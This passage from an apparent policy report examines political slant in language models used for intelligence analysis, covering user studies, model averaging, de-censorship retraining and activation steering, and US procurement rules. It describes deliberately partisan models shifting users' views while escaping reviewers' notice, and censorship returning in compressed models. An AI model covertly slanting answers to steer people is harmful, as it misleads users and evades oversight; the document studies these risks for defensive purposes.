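Both groups moved money away from their own party's usual priorities. Some of these changes did not differ significantly from those in the neutral group, but the change for education was significant for both parties and both biased models.

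In the other task, participants gave their opinions on obscure subjects before and after asking the model about them. The conservative model reduced both parties' support for policies that liberals usually favour. The liberal model did not raise that support more than the neutral model did, apparently because the neutral model had already moved both parties in a liberal direction. A service that used a supposedly neutral model as its baseline could miss such a shift.

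About 54% of the people who used a biased model recognised the bias, and their answers shifted about as much as everyone else's. People who said they knew more about AI than average shifted less in a few comparisons. Both findings are tentative, because the researchers could not randomly assign awareness or knowledge, and the groups may have been too small to reveal a modest benefit. The biased models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one and differed mainly in emphasis, for instance on safety or fairness, so a reviewer looking for loaded rhetoric would have found little.

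Analysts might do better than these participants because they know their subjects and have to defend their judgements to colleagues. The biased models were also following explicit instructions to be partisan, which makes them more extreme than most commercial models. But the participants exchanged only about five messages with the model on average, while an analyst might use the same one every day for years.

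Analysts are often advised to write down their own view before they consult a model. Participants in Fisher and colleagues' study did this in both tasks, and their views still shifted. But the habit also lets a service measure a model's influence. If analysts' estimates of the threat from country A rise by eight points on average after they consult the model, and their estimates for country B don't change, the service knows to examine the model's answers about A. Those answers may include evidence that the analysts had missed, or they may be slanted.

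Research on security tasks suggests that training helps only if there is enough of it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. A half-day introduction to AI could therefore make analysts more trusting of it.

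Time pressure makes review harder. *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson's September 2026 essay in the CIA's journal, argues that software that rewards speed and readability gradually makes deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and that this seldom shows up as an immediate error. Suppose an office has 40 hours of reviewers' time a week. If analysts write ten drafts, reviewers can spend four hours on each. If a model helps analysts write 30, reviewers have 80 minutes for each, and the drafts probably read more smoothly.

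Martin, writing in the same journal, divides what policymakers delegate to intelligence services into sensing and sense-making. An analyst who asks a model to summarise the reports passes part of the sense-making on to a system the policymaker never chose. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* adds that models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, which can spread as analysts share their work. These are practitioners' arguments rather than experiments, but they fit Fisher and colleagues' findings.

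### Comparing several models

A service could also put the same question to several models and average their estimates. Suppose that model *i* estimates the probability of an attack as:

*x*ᵢ = *t* + *b* + *d*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

Here *t* is the right figure, *b* is a slant that all the models share, *d*ᵢ is the model's own additional slant, and *e*ᵢ is random error. The average of *n* models is:

*t* + *b* + (1/*n*) Σ *d*ᵢ + (1/*n*) Σ *e*ᵢ

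If the models' own slants and errors are independent and centred on zero, the last two terms shrink as the service adds models. The shared slant *b* stays the same. The table gives an invented example with four models and no random error.

| Model | Right figure | Shared slant | Own slant | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | +10 | +12 | 52% |
| 2 | 30% | +10 | +4 | 44% |
| 3 | 30% | +10 | −6 | 34% |
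| 4 | 30% | +10 | −10 | 30% |
| Average | 30% | +10 | 0 | 40% |

Averaging is much better than relying on model 1, but the result is still ten points too high. Model 4 happens to be exactly right because its own slant cancels the shared one. A service that discarded the lowest estimate as an outlier would move the average further from the truth, to 43%.

A second model is useful to the extent that its slant differs from the first's. Several findings suggest that models share much of their slant. The pretraining datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined had nearly the same political balance. In Abboud and colleagues' war-crimes cases, American, European and Chinese models taken together tended to favour Ukraine over Russia, according to the model used as judge.

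The Washington Post's audit suggests the same about American politics. Claude Opus 4.8 gave one-sided left-leaning answers less often than GPT-5.5, but it never gave only right-leaning arguments, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. An average of the two would still have leaned left, although the Post's 30-word limit exaggerated the lean of both. Anything a service gives all its models, such as a length limit, a leading question or a one-sided set of documents, can also become part of *b*.

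Models also make the same mistakes on non-political questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the three wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that more accurate models will not necessarily give better second opinions.

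Models differ more on some subjects than on others. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, for example, differed more on China. Averaging their answers would not reliably produce the right one, since the midpoint between a slant of +20 and one of −4 is still +8. The disagreement is more useful as a signal to go back to the reports.

Known slants can also make a model's answer more informative. Suppose the evidence so far suggests a 25% chance that A will attack, and a service asks two models whether an attack is coming. One model is slanted toward A. In past tests, it answered yes in 60% of cases where an attack followed and 5% of cases where none did. The other is slanted against A, and it answered yes in 95% of cases where an attack followed and 50% where none did. A yes from the first model multiplies the odds of an attack by 12 and raises the probability to 80%. A yes from the second multiplies the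 odds by 1.9 and raises the probability only to 39%. These figures are invented, and few services will have enough past cases to estimate real ones. But the example shows why a service should choose a second model with a different slant, not just a different brand.

### Retraining and internal adjustment

If a service knows which way a model is slanted, it can try to remove the slant with further training. The best-known attempt is R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American search company Perplexity released in February 2025. Perplexity's experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. The company collected 40,000 prompts on those topics in several languages and trained the model on full answers to them. On a test of more than 1,000 examples, Perplexity found that the new model evaded questions far less often than the original and reasoned roughly as well.

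*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) probed a smaller version of R1 1776 for subjects it would not discuss and found that some of the censorship remained. The full-precision model answered freely, but refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's position returned in a compressed copy, which stores each parameter with fewer digits. Organisations often compress models to run them on their own hardware, so an intelligence service that tested the full model and then installed a compressed one could bring back a slant it thought it had removed.

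In November 2025, the Spanish company Multiverse Computing announced a version of DeepSeek-R1 that was 55% smaller and, according to the company, free of official censorship. The company used GPT-5 to judge the model's answers to about 25 questions, too few to support such a broad claim given that Perplexity had listed 300 topics.

Researchers can also leave the parameters alone and change a model's internal activity while it writes. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, studied models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They looked for a direction *v* in the model's activity that separates cases where it skips its reasoning and gives a stock answer from cases where it reasons normally. They then subtracted a multiple of that direction:

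*h*′ = *h* − α*v*

Here *h* is the list of numbers that represents the text at one point in the network, and α sets the strength of the change. After the change, the model reasoned about subjects it had avoided. The method takes little compute and is easy to reverse. But it depends on finding the right direction, and Tam's experiment with partisan text showed that pushing a model along a political direction does not always produce the expected political slant.

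All these methods mainly address refusals and evasions, which are easy to count. A model that no longer refuses to discuss the collision between A's coast guard ship and B's fishing boat may still call the ship's voyage a "patrol". The evidence on whether new owners can train such habits out of Chinese models is mixed.

Retraining also gives the new owner the same power over a model's answers that the old one had. Perplexity chose both the topics and the answers. Its choices may well have been more accurate than the party's, but a model trained to give full answers on 300 subjects awkward for Beijing has had no matching training on subjects awkward for Washington. Even careful balancing can shift a model's slant, as when Graham and colleagues' balanced examples moved GPT-4.1 to the right. A service that retrains a model should therefore repeat its tests on the retrained copy it will use,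 and include subjects that the training did not cover.

### Source tracing and recorded dissent

Reviewers can do more to reduce slant if they can see how an assessment was made. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that finished documents rarely include the analyst's most important steps, such as considering alternative hypotheses and weighing source biases. Analysts had to summarize their work because recording every step took too long. The article argues that AI tools remove this limit, and proposes that intelligence services deliver a searchable log of the analysis instead of only a summary.

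A log of everything the software retrieved, unlike a list of cited sources, would show what the draft left out, such as the radar track in the collision case.

Such a log also allows a simple statistical check. Suppose the software retrieved 40 relevant reports, 20 that help A's case and 20 that help B's, and the draft cites 15 of the first group and five of the second. If the model had picked 20 reports at random, it would have favoured A this strongly in only about one draft in 520. The reports that help A might be better, so the figure does not prove a slant, but it gives the reviewer reason to read the 15 uncited reports that help B.

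A log of the reports a model retrieved omits any report the search missed. The model's explanation of how it used its sources may also be wrong, because that explanation is generated text too. A minister who is short of time will read the key judgement and not the log, so the log works as a safeguard only if someone has the time and authority to check it.

Dissent needs separate protection because summaries and averages tend to erase it. Four analysts who all put the chance of an attack at 40% and four who put it at 10%, 20%, 60% and 70% produce the same average, but a decision-maker should hear that the second group disagrees. A service could have a model write a counter-argument to every assessment, but it would share the draft's slant if the same model wrote both. An analyst's written dissent is more valuable, provided the model that edits the final version does not tone it down.

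Recording dissent can expose dissenters to retaliation. Tulsi Gabbard removed the National Intelligence Council's acting chair after he stood by the Venezuela assessment. A detailed log of who argued what would help an honest inquiry into politicisation, but it would also give a vindictive leader a list of people to punish. A service could reduce this risk by circulating the arguments with the assessment and giving the names only to its ombuds.

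### What American agencies must ask of vendors

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. It allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The "ideological neutrality" principle prohibits manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

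In memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies. The memo restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". It requires agencies to write the principles into new contracts for language models and to ask vendors for evidence.

| When | What the vendor supplies |
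|---|---|
| Always | An acceptable use policy; a summary of the model's training, risks or test scores; guides for users; a way to report answers that break the principles |
| If the agency wants more | System prompts; content filters; steps in training that affect accuracy; methods and results of bias tests; training done abroad; changes made to satisfy foreign governments; changes made by resellers |
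| Also if the agency wants more | Tools for adding instructions, comparing models and making a model cite its sources |

Agencies should avoid demanding trade secrets such as model weights where they can. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

The information in the second row of the table would be valuable to an intelligence service, because it covers several of the ways slant enters a model and outsiders can seldom get it for commercial models. But an agency has to ask for it, and the minimum package would reveal little about a model's politics. Lawfare criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts "a free pass". The second criticism is slightly overstated, since the memo tells agencies to amend existing contracts where practicable,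 at the latest before extending them.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing contracts, asked for comments in June on a draft of its own clause, in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the draft barred contractors from intentionally embedding ideological judgements through training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents or system prompts. The draft therefore covered companies that adapt a model as well as those that build one.

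The June draft also let the government run automated tests for bias and truthfulness without revealing the questions or methods. Contractors had to report any change that materially increased a model's bias within seven days of identifying it. A contractor that failed to fix a violation after written notice could lose the contract and have to pay towards removing the system, up to a cap. The government had to explain why it was ending the contract.

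Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued the clause at the start of October 2026 without waiting for formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October and includes some changes industry groups requested, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

In a memo on 20 October, the Pentagon's contracting chief, John Tenaglia, told the armed services, several commands and the defence agencies that they must comply with the White House's principles. Harper reports that the memo comes with templates for choosing what evidence to request, instructing vendors and writing the contract, and that each office can adapt the templates to the risk.

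### Whether the rules cover intelligence systems

M-26-04's binding requirements probably do not apply to most AI systems used in intelligence analysis. The memo exempts national security systems, a legal category that includes systems used for intelligence activities, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. It refers the agencies that run such systems to other policies, including the intelligence community's own AI ethics principles. A model that helps CIA analysts draft assessments on a classified network would therefore fall outside the binding requirements, but the assessments themselves would still have to meet Directive 203.

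The rules could still reach intelligence work in two ways. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, notes that intelligence agencies buy heavily through GSA's contracts, so they could receive models on the clause's terms. The Pentagon's memo also went to the defence agencies, which include the Defense Intelligence Agency. But that memo implements the White House memo, which contains the exemption, so the rules may still not cover a classified analysis tool.

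The Pentagon had already adopted a broader standard. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department not to use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objective answers. *Governance as a “Blocker”* observes that his strategy made "model objectivity" a primary standard for purchases without defining it. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is quoted in the institute's *Tech leader* asking, "What does objectivity mean when assessing adversary intentions?"

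### The argument over the government's definition

The government has a reasonable case for setting some standard. Agencies rely on what these models write, and supporters of both American parties perceive a left lean in them. The executive order gives examples, including an image model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. A buyer may specify what it wants, and these rules cover only what agencies buy, not what companies offer the public. The budget office's guidance is milder than the order's title suggests. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) found that it reads much like the government's usual approach to high-risk contracts, although David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said the order was aimed mainly at DEI.

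The software industry objects that nobody can meet the standard. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, told GSA that "neutral" and "nonpartisan" are too vague to turn into technical measures. It also said the June draft contradicted itself by requiring contractors to reduce bias while seeming to discourage them from filtering a model's answers. Many contractors only resell or adapt somebody else's model and cannot change how it behaves. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that objected to the draft.

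The complaint about vagueness is sound. Equal treatment, fidelity to the evidence and equal approval can each require a different answer to the same question, and a contractor cannot prepare for a test without knowing which standard the government will apply. The Alliance's remedy is weaker. It wants contractors to promise only "commercially reasonable efforts" and the government to be responsible for the neutrality of any model it operates, which would leave an agency with little recourse against a vendor whose model was plainly slanted.

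The word "intentionally" creates a different kind of gap. A model that leans because of its web training text, or because a small majority of raters preferred one side's wording, does not break the neutrality principle, since nobody meant to slant it. The truth-seeking principle might still apply if the model's answers were false, but a slanted assessment can consist entirely of true sentences. The rules are therefore weaker against the kinds of slant that researchers have measured most often than against deliberate tampering.

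Civil liberties groups fear that the government will impose a slant of its own. In comments from April 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners accused the administration of using purchasing rules as a weapon to influence how AI companies develop their models (EFF, 2026). When the same groups responded to the June draft, the Electronic Privacy Information Center welcomed the draft's privacy protections but asked for the unbiased AI principles to be removed (EPIC, 2026). Undefined standards, government-run tests and the threat of termination could together push developers to adjust their models to suit whichever administration is in office.

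There is no public evidence yet that an agency has used the neutrality rules in this way. The closest case is the administration's dispute with Anthropic, which Trump called a "radical left, woke" company while ordering agencies to stop using its models. The dispute began over Anthropic's limits on military uses, not the politics of its models' answers, but it shows that the government will use its buying power against an AI company and cite the company's politics as part of the reason.

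China's rules apply to any model that a company offers to the public, whereas an American company can decline to sell to the government, publish a model that officials dislike, and challenge their decisions in court. But China's standard lists the risks that a developer must test for, while GSA's June draft let the government keep its tests secret. A company that prefers to maintain only one model might also adjust its public version to pass those tests.

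Errors in official tests would be especially risky for intelligence work because every vendor would have to pass the same tests. Suppose the government's benchmark places the neutral point five points too far in one direction, and every vendor trains its model until the benchmark shows no slant. In the averaging formula, each model's own slant *d*ᵢ falls to zero and the shared slant *b* becomes five points. The models would then agree with one another, so an analyst would not detect the shared slant by comparing them.

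Secret tests have a purpose, since a vendor that knows the questions can train its model to answer those and nothing else. The government could keep the questions secret until it has used them, then publish them with the scoring rules so that outsiders could check both for slant. It could also have people from both parties write the questions, and include pairs that differ only in which party or country they name. For models that agencies use to judge foreign threats, it could take some questions from old forecasts with known outcomes, which would leave officials less room to decide what counts as neutral.
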